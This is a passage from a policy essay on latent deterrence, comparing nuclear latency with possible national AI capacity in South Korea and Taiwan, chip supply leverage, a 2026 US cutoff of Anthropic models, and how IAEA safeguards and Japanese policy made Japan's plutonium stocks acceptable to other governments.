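Because of the problem with beliefs, Fuhrmann relied more on case studies than he had planned. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 argued that nuclear latency increased the country's bargaining power. In 1987 the newspaper *El País* reported that Spanish officials regarded their capability as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. Two former Japanese defence ministers have described their country's nuclear latency as a deterrent. These statements are good evidence that officials believed in latent deterrence, but they don't show that anyone was deterred, and officials who support an expensive program have reasons to praise its effects.

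The most useful evidence would come from a government that wanted to attack but decided against it because of a possible bomb. Ford thought he saw something close to this in December 2024, when he said that Iran's progress had clearly deterred President Joe Biden to some extent. Biden had opposed an Israeli strike on Iranian nuclear facilities. In June 2025, under a different American president, Israel and the United States attacked those facilities.

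### Leverage over a patron

A latent state may have more leverage over its patron than over its enemies. A patron usually wants to keep its ally from building a bomb but has little reason to attack the ally. The ally can therefore ask for something in return for not building one, such as more troops or a firmer promise of protection.

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a country can best use its ability to build a bomb to win concessions when it has a moderate amount of latency. If a bomb is many years away, Washington has no need to offer anything. If the country can already make fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others may doubt that concessions would prevent a bomb. American behaviour partly fits this pattern. Washington has tended to make more friendly overtures to countries with small, openly acknowledged enrichment or reprocessing plants, but fewer to countries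 that try to keep their plants secret.

Fuhrmann finds that American allies that acquired nuclear latency while showing restraint eventually had more US troops on their soil. He thinks Washington was trying to reassure them so that they would not build a bomb. But a shared threat could have led both the ally to seek latency and Washington to send troops, which would produce the same pattern without any bargaining. A patron can also respond with pressure instead of rewards, as the United States did with South Korea in the 1970s.

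Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree about whether countries very close to a bomb can reassure others that they won't build one. Volpe thinks proving restraint becomes too hard once a country has made the bomb material. Fuhrmann thinks treaty membership, inspections and the absence of weapons work can still reassure others. Japan's case supports Fuhrmann's view, because Japan has had separated plutonium for decades and few foreign governments treat a Japanese bomb as inevitable. The two disagree partly because Volpe studies how countries extract concessions, while Fuhrmann mainly studies how they prevent attacks.

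In the August 2026 interview *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to use latent deterrence. All three can make bomb material, and few foreign observers believe any of them has a secret crash program. He suggested that American allies could direct the threat of building a bomb at adversaries such as China. Japan's position is probably the strongest, because it has its own stock of plutonium and faces hostile neighbours with nuclear weapons. Germany and the Netherlands depend on Urenco, whose ownership they share with Britain, so neither could easily use Urenco's plants for weapons work alone.

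South Korea and Taiwan don't meet Fuhrmann's first condition because neither has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Taiwan also faces the threat of a quick invasion, which latency is least likely to deter. Fuhrmann thinks a country would have to be within days of a bomb to deter one, and Taiwan is years away.

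## Whether a latent AI capacity could deter

South Korea and Taiwan cannot rely on nuclear latency, so they might hope to deter a rival with AI instead. Threatening to build a frontier model would probably do little to protect them, because the harm would arrive slowly and nobody could predict how large it would be. A model that a country could switch to quickly would be more useful against a foreign supplier, because losing access to the supplier's model would do less harm. South Korea and Taiwan can also threaten to withhold the memory and chips that other countries' AI companies need, but that is very different from threatening to build something.

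### The three routes applied to AI

The first route, threatening only to arm, can work with nuclear weapons because they limit what a rival's armed forces dare to do. A South Korean frontier model would have no such definite effect. It would give North Korea a better-equipped neighbor and American and Chinese developers another competitor, but it would not force any of them to give up a plan they cared about.

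The threat must also come with a promise of restraint, which South Korea has not made. It plans to go ahead with its frontier project whatever North Korea does. Restraint would mean giving up more than it does with nuclear weapons, because a country's hospitals, factories and offices could use advanced AI every day.

Fuhrmann (2025) argues in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that American allies usually direct their threats to build nuclear weapons at Washington. In 1973 Spain showed Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a study concluding that it could build a bomb quickly, to press the United States to do more to protect it. Fuhrmann warns that such threats lose their force if Washington welcomes the bomb, and Donald Trump has in the past endorsed a Japanese one. A threat to build a national AI model has the same weakness. Washington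 has not stopped Nvidia from promising South Korea a large supply of accelerators, so it probably doesn't yet think a Korean model is worth making concessions to prevent.

In the second route, the country would build the model during a war and then use it, perhaps to break into enemy networks or find targets. Building it would take months even if everything were ready, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use it. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's point that technologies with many uses can take years or decades to spread. The armed forces would have to adjust far less to use a bomb, since one aircraft can deliver it.

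The third route, doubt, looks more promising because outsiders would find a powerful model harder to detect than a bomb. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still didn't want to believe the evidence. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking.

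A rival would have less to fear from a hidden model than from a hidden bomb. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50-50 chance that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons, which could destroy cities. Fuhrmann thinks this estimate may have influenced some American officials who were considering an attack in 1994. One or two secret models, by contrast, might be only slightly better than those on sale. A rival could also estimate the limits of a South Korean model from the government's published purchases of accelerators.

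### What would make frontier AI as dangerous as a bomb

The stakes would be comparable if AI could take away a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways this could happen. AI could help an attacker find and destroy every nuclear weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or make missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

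Finding the weapons is difficult even with excellent software. Seawater blocks radar, so an attacker looking for submarines would have to combine faint sounds, small magnetic disturbances and satellite images of wakes. Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to find because AI can search satellite pictures faster than analysts can, but the launchers' owners can respond cheaply by building decoys or hanging nets over roads.

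The attacker would also need to be nearly certain of success. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, and two or three would survive on average. At 99 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only about 60 percent. The attacker could not test the plan beforehand either.

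The other two methods, attacking command systems and missile defence, have similar problems. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on missile defences that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. He and Lalwani were least sure about cyberattacks on command networks. They gave the interview before the release of Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, so the danger from cyberattacks may have grown.

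Some strategists think an attacker could benefit without destroying everything. The United States has long planned to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the reasoning that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. This reasoning would be less comforting for South Korea, because about half its population lives in and around Seoul.

Economic strength from AI would be a poor substitute for military power. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet Winter-Levy noted that they have little ability to make North Korea do things it strongly opposes. AI could threaten nuclear-armed countries' ability to retaliate only if it improved faster than they could adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take that possibility seriously, and point out that better analysis of existing intelligence data could give one side an advantage without the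 other noticing.

Even then, a latent country would be badly placed to benefit, because it would start building in a crisis and finish behind the frontier. By that time, its enemies would already have had to defend themselves against stronger American or Chinese models.

### A threat against North Korea

Suppose North Korea prepares to seize a small South Korean island in 2028. South Korea warns that it will respond to an attack by putting all of its frontier project's chips into a crash program to train a new model. North Korea could take the island in days. The resulting model would arrive six to nine months later, and would probably be weaker than those American companies were already selling and perhaps no better than a Chinese model that anyone could download.

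North Korea might really fear that the model could find its missile launchers. South Korea already plans to use conventional weapons against the North's nuclear forces in a war, and Rehman asks how better AI for tracking and targeting would affect stability on the peninsula. North Korea might respond by spreading out its launchers or authorizing junior officers to fire them. In 2022 it said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. A more capable South Korean model could therefore make a crisis more dangerous.

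The threat fails here partly because it is latent. If South Korea already had a model that could weaken the attack on the island, North Korea would have to take it into account before attacking. That would be ordinary military deterrence, which depends on having the system ready.

### A supplier that cuts off access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos models. Three days later the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that Anthropic could not practically screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control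 aimed at specific AI models.

The ban was temporary, but it alarmed American allies. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean AI official, warned in August that such controls could return at any time. Washington later gave some allies limited access to Mythos, according to a SoylentNews (2026) summary of press coverage. South Korea had meanwhile decided to add security data to the training of a domestic model, which it hoped to have ready by the end of the year. It is unclear whether any ally's plan to build its own model influenced Washington.

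A country with a good substitute could more easily refuse a supplier's demands. Suppose a supplier wants a concession that would cost South Korea 100 units of whatever it values. Losing access costs 10 units a month, and both sides expect the cutoff to last 24 months. A substitute that arrives after *s* months restores 70 percent of what South Korea lost. The total loss is then:

10 × *s* + 3 × (24 − *s*)

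The numbers are invented, except that the delays for building a new model are the ones estimated earlier.

| Substitute | Ready after | Loss from refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 240 | Give in |
| New model, starting without chips or staff | 18 months | 198 | Give in |
| New model, with everything in place | 6 months | 114 | Give in |
| Open-weight model, already adapted and tested | 1 month | 79 | Refuse |

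With these numbers, refusing is cheaper only if the substitute is ready within four months. A government that wanted to resist pressure would therefore do better to keep an adapted model running than to plan a crash program. But open-weight models may become a less reliable option. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that licences are getting stricter. Moonshot, for example, requires any company earning more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to negotiate a separate agreement for Kimi K3. They also think OpenAI and Anthropic might eventually stop letting outside software use their most capable models.

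Whether the substitute deters a cutoff depends on what the supplier wants. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* distinguishes punishment, which makes an action's consequences worse, from denial, which makes the action less likely to succeed. If the supplier wants a concession, a visible substitute can deter a cutoff by denial, because the supplier expects the pressure to fail.

In June 2026 the United States acted after discovering that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. It was not trying to extract anything from South Korea, so a South Korean substitute would not have changed the decision. The substitute would have served as insurance by reducing the damage, even if Washington had not known about it. Having one might even make cutoffs slightly more likely, since Washington would have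 less reason to worry about hurting an ally that could manage without the model.

South Koreans mostly describe their program as insurance too. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said that a country without its own AI would end up depending on someone else (심, 2026, *AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유*). Sung Kim, the head of Upstage, told reporters that countries controlling the basic technology could restrict access at any time. The need for domestic AI is especially clear in the systems that protect power grids and other critical infrastructure. Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fear of losing foreign models sped up the government's plan for its own security model.

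### Threatening to withhold chips and memory

A threat to withhold chips or memory avoids several weaknesses of a threat to build a model. The factories already exist, so the harm could begin as soon as customers ran through their stocks. Customers know how much they buy and can estimate what they would lose. They can also see from continued deliveries that the supplier is keeping its promise not to cut them off.

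Nam's *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that after the June cutoff, commentators urged South Korea both to build its own model and to use its place in the chip supply chain. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) offered the example of the Netherlands, which has a place in every major negotiation on chip export controls because of ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet machines.

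South Korea's memory firms give it some of the same influence, but they are not the only suppliers, and Chinese competitors are catching up. The Korea Times' *What China's HBM catch-up should teach Korea* (2026) reports that the Chinese company CXMT planned to raise about $4.2 billion to expand memory production. By one industry estimate, CXMT employs more than 200 South Korean engineers. South Korean firms are still ahead because they already make newer generations of high-bandwidth memory, and to catch up CXMT would also have to produce large quantities with few defects. The article advises South Korea to become a partner that allied AI companies cannot do without.

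An open threat would be hard to carry out. If South Korea responded to a cutoff of American models by withholding memory chips, it would hurt both its patron, the United States, and Nvidia, which supplies its accelerators. SK Hynix and Samsung would lose their best customers, who would pay competitors to expand. South Korea's leverage probably works better in private negotiations, where officials on both sides understand the dependence and no shipments have to stop.

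The United States has more experience using Asian chip factories as leverage than the countries that host them do. When it put the Chinese company Huawei on its export control list in 2019, TSMC quickly stopped doing business with Huawei, and South Korean firms had to follow the same rules.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

The claim that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion is called the "silicon shield". Craig Addison popularised the term in a 2001 book, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish research institute. According to this argument, China would hesitate to attack because a war would interrupt its own supply of chips, about a third of which come from Taiwan, Asia Times reports. Other countries, above all the United States, would also have a stronger reason to come to Taiwan's aid.

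Unlike a threat to withhold chips, the shield does not require a decision by Taiwan's government. A war would stop production through damage, power cuts or the loss of foreign parts. This makes the harm easy to believe, but it also means that Taiwan cannot control the harm, which would fall on both friends and enemies.

The case that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips deters it from invading is weak. Hsu (2022) argued that this dependence had protected Taiwan, because China could not simply seize the industry. A rival theory is that the factories give China another reason to annex the island, though captured factories would soon need software, machines and spare parts from countries opposed to the invasion. But experts interviewed for Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* generally considered the argument about China's access to chips outdated and misguided. China has not invaded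 since Addison's book appeared, but it had not invaded in the preceding half-century either, so its restraint is little evidence that chips deter it.

Experts disagree more about the American half of the argument. During two crises in the 1950s, decades before TSMC existed, US officials threatened to use nuclear weapons if China invaded Taiwan, so chips aren't needed to explain American interest in the island. They may still add to it, because losing Taiwan's factories would now stop most production of the accelerators that American AI companies depend on. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns that this dependence could also draw the United States into a war it would rather avoid.

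### Moving production abroad

TSMC is investing $265 billion in factories in Arizona, which the US government has pressed for. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2026 that tariffs were coming for companies that did not make chips in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the large Taiwanese chip-packaging company ASE, said of manufacturing abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

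Some people in Taiwan fear that the move will leave the island with less leverage to secure protection, DW reports. If American factories could meet American needs, the United States would lose less by abandoning Taiwan. After TSMC promised a further $100 billion in July, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

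Many of the scholars in Domino Theory's article see little danger because they expect Taiwan to remain the center of advanced chipmaking. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* goes further, arguing that closer partnerships between American and Taiwanese companies could strengthen the shield. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit.

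The optimists are probably right for the next few years, since new factories take time to build and the newest processes start in Taiwan. Their argument would weaken if TSMC moved much more of its capacity out of Taiwan. TSMC is discussing a role in Elon Musk's Terafab project in Texas, though the companies have not agreed on anything. Morningstar analysts estimate that matching the project's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*.

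Taiwan is also reducing China's dependence on Taiwanese factories. Its economy minister said in October 2026 that the government would add advanced chips and AI servers to its list of controlled goods, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime. China has less to lose from a war if it cannot buy the best chips in peacetime. The new rules would bring Taiwan closer to American policy, so the government apparently values Washington's goodwill more than China's dependence on its chips.

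Taiwanese officials avoid presenting chips as a threat. François Wu, the deputy foreign minister, said in September that Taiwan used technology "to connect with the world, not to control it". The Straits Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026) reports that President Lai Ching-te emphasised the same month that Taiwan kept its promises to supply the world. This is sensible because Taiwan's best customers are also its protectors, and an explicit threat to stop deliveries would encourage them to move production out of Taiwan even faster.

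## How safeguards and openness made Japan's capability acceptable

Japan keeps enough separated plutonium on its territory for more than a thousand bombs, yet most governments outside its immediate neighborhood don't treat the country as a danger. Japan earned this tolerance by publicly renouncing nuclear weapons, opening its plants to inspectors and accepting American conditions on its fuel. Because inspectors cannot account for every bomb's worth of plutonium in a large plant, other governments also rely on Japan's alliance with the United States and on how hard it would be for a Japanese leader to reverse these policies.

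### The decision against a bomb

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Two months later Eisaku Sato, Japan's prime minister, told the American ambassador that it was only common sense to have nuclear weapons if others had them. In January 1965 President Lyndon Johnson assured Sato that the United States would protect Japan.

Sato's government still studied the nuclear option. The cabinet's intelligence office commissioned a small group of academics, who wrote secret reports in 1968 and 1970. The *Asahi Shimbun* revealed the reports in 1994. The academics found that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily but advised against it. They argued that Japan's population and industry were so concentrated that a handful of hydrogen bombs could destroy the country, and that an arsenal would alarm its neighbors and isolate it diplomatically. Yasuhiro Nakasone, who ran the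 Defense Agency in 1970, later wrote that experts had told him Japan could build nuclear weapons in five years for 200 billion yen, but had nowhere to test one.

Sato announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles to a parliamentary committee on 11 December 1967. Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow anyone to bring them into the country. A parliamentary resolution in 1971 made the principles settled national policy, though not law. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 had already limited nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

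Japan's renunciation of nuclear weapons was less complete than it sounded. In September 1969 an internal foreign ministry paper advised Japan to go without nuclear weapons while always keeping the economic and technical potential to make them. *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, a hostile commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this an undeclared fourth principle. The ministry paper is good evidence that some officials wanted to hedge in 1969, but weak evidence about why later governments built particular plants. In November 1969 Sato secretly agreed with President Richard Nixon that American forces could bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency after the island returned to Japan.

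Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Some conservatives wanted to keep the option of a bomb. The nuclear industry worried that IAEA inspectors would treat Japan more strictly than Western European countries, which had their own joint inspectorate. Japan's eventual agreement with the IAEA let a Japanese authority keep the accounts of nuclear material and do some of the checking, while the IAEA verified its work.

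### American consent to reprocessing

Less than a year after Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States tried to stop it from using its first reprocessing plant. Japan had built the plant at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, with French help, and it was ready to start. But the spent fuel came from uranium that the United States had enriched, and a 1968 agreement allowed Japan to reprocess such fuel only if both governments judged that safeguards would be effective. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States and urged other countries to hold back too. India had used plutonium from a civilian reactor for its nuclear test in 1974.

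The Japanese government regarded reprocessing as essential for a country with almost no fuel of its own. It also objected that Washington was denying a treaty member something that Britain, France and West Germany were free to do. In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Japan could keep its Tokai plant and process up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel there over two years, less than a quarter of the plant's rated capacity. Japan postponed building a plant to turn the plutonium into powder, and later adopted a method that mixes the plutonium with an equal amount of uranium, to avoid storing pure plutonium. It also let American, French and IAEA specialists test new inspection equipment at Tokai, where the IAEA could learn how to inspect a reprocessing plant.

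For the next decade, Japan still needed American approval for each batch of American-origin fuel it wanted to reprocess or ship to Europe. An agreement that took effect in July 1988 replaced these approvals with 30 years of advance consent for a list of plants under IAEA safeguards. Some members of Congress objected that the United States was giving up its veto for a generation. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent if reprocessing threatened American security or greatly raised the risk of proliferation.

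Japan's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States renewed automatically in July 2018, and either government can now end it with six months' notice. Japan's permission to reprocess spent fuel therefore has no fixed expiry date, but it is less secure than it was during the agreement's first 30 years. Two weeks after the renewal, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the country's plutonium stock and not let it grow beyond its existing level of about 47 tonnes. American officials had been pressing Japan for a limit.

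### How inspectors check a reprocessing plant

Inspectors start work before a plant opens. At Rokkasho, which has still not entered commercial service, they compared the pipes and tanks with the drawings during construction, because a hidden pipe would be almost impossible to find behind thick concrete once the plant became radioactive.

When spent fuel arrives, inspectors count the assemblies and cameras monitor the storage pool. Operators then chop up the fuel and dissolve it in nitric acid. Until this point, the amount of plutonium is only an estimate based on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. In the first large tank, the input accountability tank, the operator measures the volume of the solution and takes samples. A laboratory then measures how much plutonium each litre contains. The IAEA and Japan share a laboratory at Rokkasho for this, so the radioactive samples don't have to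 be sent to Austria.

Sensors in the later tanks record the level and density of the liquid, so an unexplained drop will show up. At the end of the process, instruments count the neutrons coming from the canisters of finished powder to check their contents. Inspectors seal the canisters, and cameras cover the store. Inspectors are present around the clock while the plant separates plutonium.

Once a year the operator stops the plant, flushes out the equipment and measures everything left inside. The inspectors then check the books with a simple sum:

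Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,950. It should have 150 kilograms left. If the measurement finds only 120, 30 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone else might have the missing plutonium, or it might be stuck to the inside of a pipe or lost in the waste. It might also never have existed, because the first measurement was slightly too high.

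This accounting covers only the plants and material that a government has declared. After the IAEA discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret program alongside its declared one, it drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. They can visit at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. Japan brought its protocol into force in December 1999. In 2004 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use, and it has reached the same conclusion since. This means that inspectors have accounted for the declared material and have also looked for secret activity and found no sign of it. Japan also benefited because the IAEA could make fewer routine visits to its ordinary reactors.

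### What the accounting can miss

At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's standard for overall measurement error at a reprocessing plant is 1 percent, which at Rokkasho would be about 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

The smallest theft that inspectors could reliably detect from the accounts alone is larger than the usual measurement error of 80 kilograms. If they accept that measurement error will cause a false alarm 5 percent of the time, they must set the alarm level at 1.65 times the usual error. For a theft to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm, it must exceed that level by another 1.65 times the error. The total is 3.3 × 80, or 264 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs. The physicist Marvin Miller made a similar calculation in 1990 and got 246 kilograms.

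Inspectors can improve on this by closing the accounts more often, because less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year. The table assumes that the error remains 1 percent of the plutonium processed and that operators can measure what is in the tanks without stopping the plant.

| Accounts closed | Plutonium processed (kg) | 1% error (kg) | Reliably detectable loss (kg) | Significant quantities |
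|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 | 80 | 264 | 33 |
| Every three months | 2,000 | 20 | 66 | 8 |
| Every month | 667 | 6.7 | 22 | 3 |
| Every week | 154 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.6 |

Frequent accounts can reveal a sudden large theft but often miss a slow one. Someone who took 8 kilograms over a year would remove only 0.67 kilograms a month, a tenth of the monthly error. Adding up twelve months helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel and the total error is about 23 kilograms. But if an instrument always reads slightly high, the same error repeats each month and the total grows towards 80 kilograms.

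The cameras, seals and tank sensors are meant to cover this gap. A thief would have to move the plutonium past detectors without disturbing the readings, and a government stealing from its own plant would have to involve many of the staff. This makes a secret theft much harder than the accounting error alone implies. It is difficult to say how much harder, because nobody can calculate a camera system's reliability the way they can a scale's.

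Inspection also gives little warning if a government openly starts building a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium oxide, even when mixed with uranium, into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks. A state that had prepared everything else could therefore have a weapon before other governments agreed on a response.

### Japan's missing and omitted plutonium

Plutonium accounting has gone wrong at Japan's own plants. In 1994 the public learned that about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up at a fuel factory at Tokai, as powder settled in the sealed boxes where machines handled it. Over the next two years the operator spent about $100 million taking apart and cleaning the equipment, which reduced the uncertain amount to less than 10 kilograms.

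In January 2003, Japanese officials acknowledged a larger gap at the Tokai reprocessing plant. Since 1977 the plant had separated 206 kilograms less plutonium than they had expected, a shortfall of about 3 percent. Three months later they said that much of the missing plutonium had gone into the waste or decayed radioactively, leaving 59 kilograms unexplained.

In 2014 it emerged that Japan had left 640 kilograms of plutonium out of the figures it voluntarily published for 2012 and 2013. The plutonium was in fuel that a power company had loaded into a reactor at Genkai, in southern Japan, shortly before the 2011 Fukushima accident. The accident kept the reactor shut, and the company later took the fuel out unused. Officials explained that they didn't count fuel inside a reactor. The omission affected only the published figures, and the IAEA's inspectors continued to track the fuel itself.

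None of these cases produced evidence that anyone had diverted plutonium to a weapon. They still count against the claim that accounting alone provides reassurance, because the 206-kilogram gap built up over 25 years and inspectors could not prove at the time that its causes were innocent. Japan's openness about its mistakes probably did more for its reputation than cleaner records that outsiders could not check would have done.

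### The promise to hold no surplus

In 1991 Japan adopted a policy of holding no surplus plutonium, and a few years later it began to publish the size of its stocks. In 1997 Japan and eight other countries, including the five recognised nuclear powers, agreed to report their civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year.

The stock grew despite the promise, from about 11 tonnes at the end of 1993 to 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017. Officials defined surplus as plutonium with no planned use, and Japan always had a plan for its stock. Power companies intended to burn the plutonium in 16 to 18 ordinary reactors by 2010, and the government was developing a reactor at Monju that would run on it. But the companies fell far behind schedule, the Fukushima accident shut down the whole industry, and the government gave up on Monju in 2016.

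The 2018 promise is easier for outsiders to check because it sets a ceiling. Japan's plutonium stock was 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, 2.9 tonnes below the ceiling. Four reactors now use plutonium fuel and together consume roughly 2 tonnes a year. If Rokkasho separated 8 tonnes a year, the stock would grow by about 6 tonnes a year and pass the ceiling in six months. Japan has said it will separate only as much as its reactors can use, so unless many more reactors switch to plutonium fuel, keeping the promise would mean running a very expensive plant at about a quarter of its capacity.

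Japan has not yet had to make this choice because the plant at Rokkasho has been delayed. Construction began in 1993, and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, hoped to finish in 1997. Test runs between 2006 and 2008 separated about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium, but the plant had trouble sealing its waste in glass and then had to meet stricter safety rules after Fukushima. In August 2024 the company postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.

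### Why other governments believed Japan

If inspection gives incomplete assurance, it cannot fully explain why Washington trusted Japan with so much plutonium. The alliance is part of the explanation. Richard Samuels and James Schoff argued in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (2013) that Japanese governments re-examined the nuclear option whenever threats grew, and each time decided that American protection was the better choice. On this view, a serious loss of confidence in that protection could end Japan's restraint, whatever the inspectors found.

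Jacques Hymans put more weight on Japanese institutions. In *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), he argued that a turn to weapons would be very hard to carry out because so many bodies had gained the power to obstruct nuclear policy, including ministries, regulators, private power companies and prefectural governors. The history of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant supports his argument, since a state that cannot finish a civilian plant in 30 years with full legal backing would struggle to run a secret military one. The argument is weaker for a national emergency, when a government might override these bodies.

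In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen argued that leaders whose support depends on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons, because a bomb would endanger both. Japan is a strong case. It imports all its uranium, and suppliers such as the United States, Canada and Australia sell it only for peaceful use. If Japan built a bomb, it could lose the fuel for its reactors as well as its export markets.

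These explanations are hard to separate because Japan has had American protection, inspectors, an export economy and a public hostile to nuclear weapons throughout the past half century. Comparing Japan with South Korea and Taiwan helps a little. Both were American allies with IAEA inspectors and growing exports, yet the United States refused to let them reprocess because both had tried to build weapons. Alliance and inspection were evidently not enough to get the privileges Japan had without a record of restraint.

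Inspection probably mattered most by making Japan's nuclear record visible. It could not prevent Japan from building a bomb, but a government that wanted one would have had to deceive many people or expel the inspectors. Either step would have been a much clearer warning than a growing stockpile.

### The 2026 debate on admitting nuclear weapons

The ban on admitting nuclear weapons has always been the weakest of Japan's three non-nuclear principles. During the Cold War, American warships carrying nuclear weapons called at Japanese ports under an unwritten understanding that successive Japanese governments denied. A government panel confirmed the understanding in March 2010. Days later the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that if Japan's safety required a temporary visit by nuclear-armed ships in an emergency, the government of the day would have to stake its political survival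 on the decision and explain it to the public. Later governments adopted this position.

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, wrote in a 2024 book that Japan should keep its principles against possessing and producing nuclear weapons. According to *بعد 81 عاماً على كارثة هيروشيما وناجازاكي.. اليابان أمام معضلة نووية جديدة*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, she thought the ban on allowing them into the country was unrealistic for a country that expects American nuclear protection and could become an obstacle in an extreme crisis. By January 2026 her government was considering a review of the principles as part of its new national security strategy, though Jiji Press's *Japan May Consider Review of 3 Nonnuclear Principles* reported opposition inside the government.

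In June Prime Minister Takaichi's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the ban on admitting nuclear weapons. Her office had encouraged the party to go further than her Liberal Democrats felt able to, according to a *Mainichi Shimbun* report cited in Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). One motive was that American submarines might visit the US base at Yokosuka, near Tokyo, carrying a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States is developing and expects to deploy after 2032.

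According to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), Takaichi told parliament on 14 October that her government was upholding the principles but that their wording in the new documents was still open to discussion. The leading plan was to keep the principles and write Okada's emergency exception into the strategy. The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026) describes the condition for this exception as an extreme emergency in which Japan had no other means of defending itself. The Japan Innovation Party proposed allowing nuclear-armed ships to visit in peacetime too.

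In early December the government had not yet decided. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that an expert panel would deliver its recommendations on 7 December and the cabinet planned to approve the documents in the second half of the month. The panel's draft kept the basic idea of the principles and mentioned only in a note the case for changing the ban on admitting nuclear weapons.

Supporters of the exception can fairly say that it would change little, because it would put an existing policy in writing. Nagasaki broadcaster NCC's *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026) reports that a senior official asked how much longer governments should keep citing an answer from 2010. A 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bombing told NCC that exceptions gain a power of their own once they exist. He wanted the government to focus on preventing the kind of emergency the exception is meant for.

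Opponents also dispute the cabinet's right to decide alone. The Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki argues in *核兵器禁止条約への参加こそ、非核三原則を守る道* (2026) that parliament has repeatedly and unanimously confirmed the three non-nuclear principles since 1971, so one government should not change them without a parliamentary debate. The parliamentary session was due to end on 12 December, before the planned cabinet decision.

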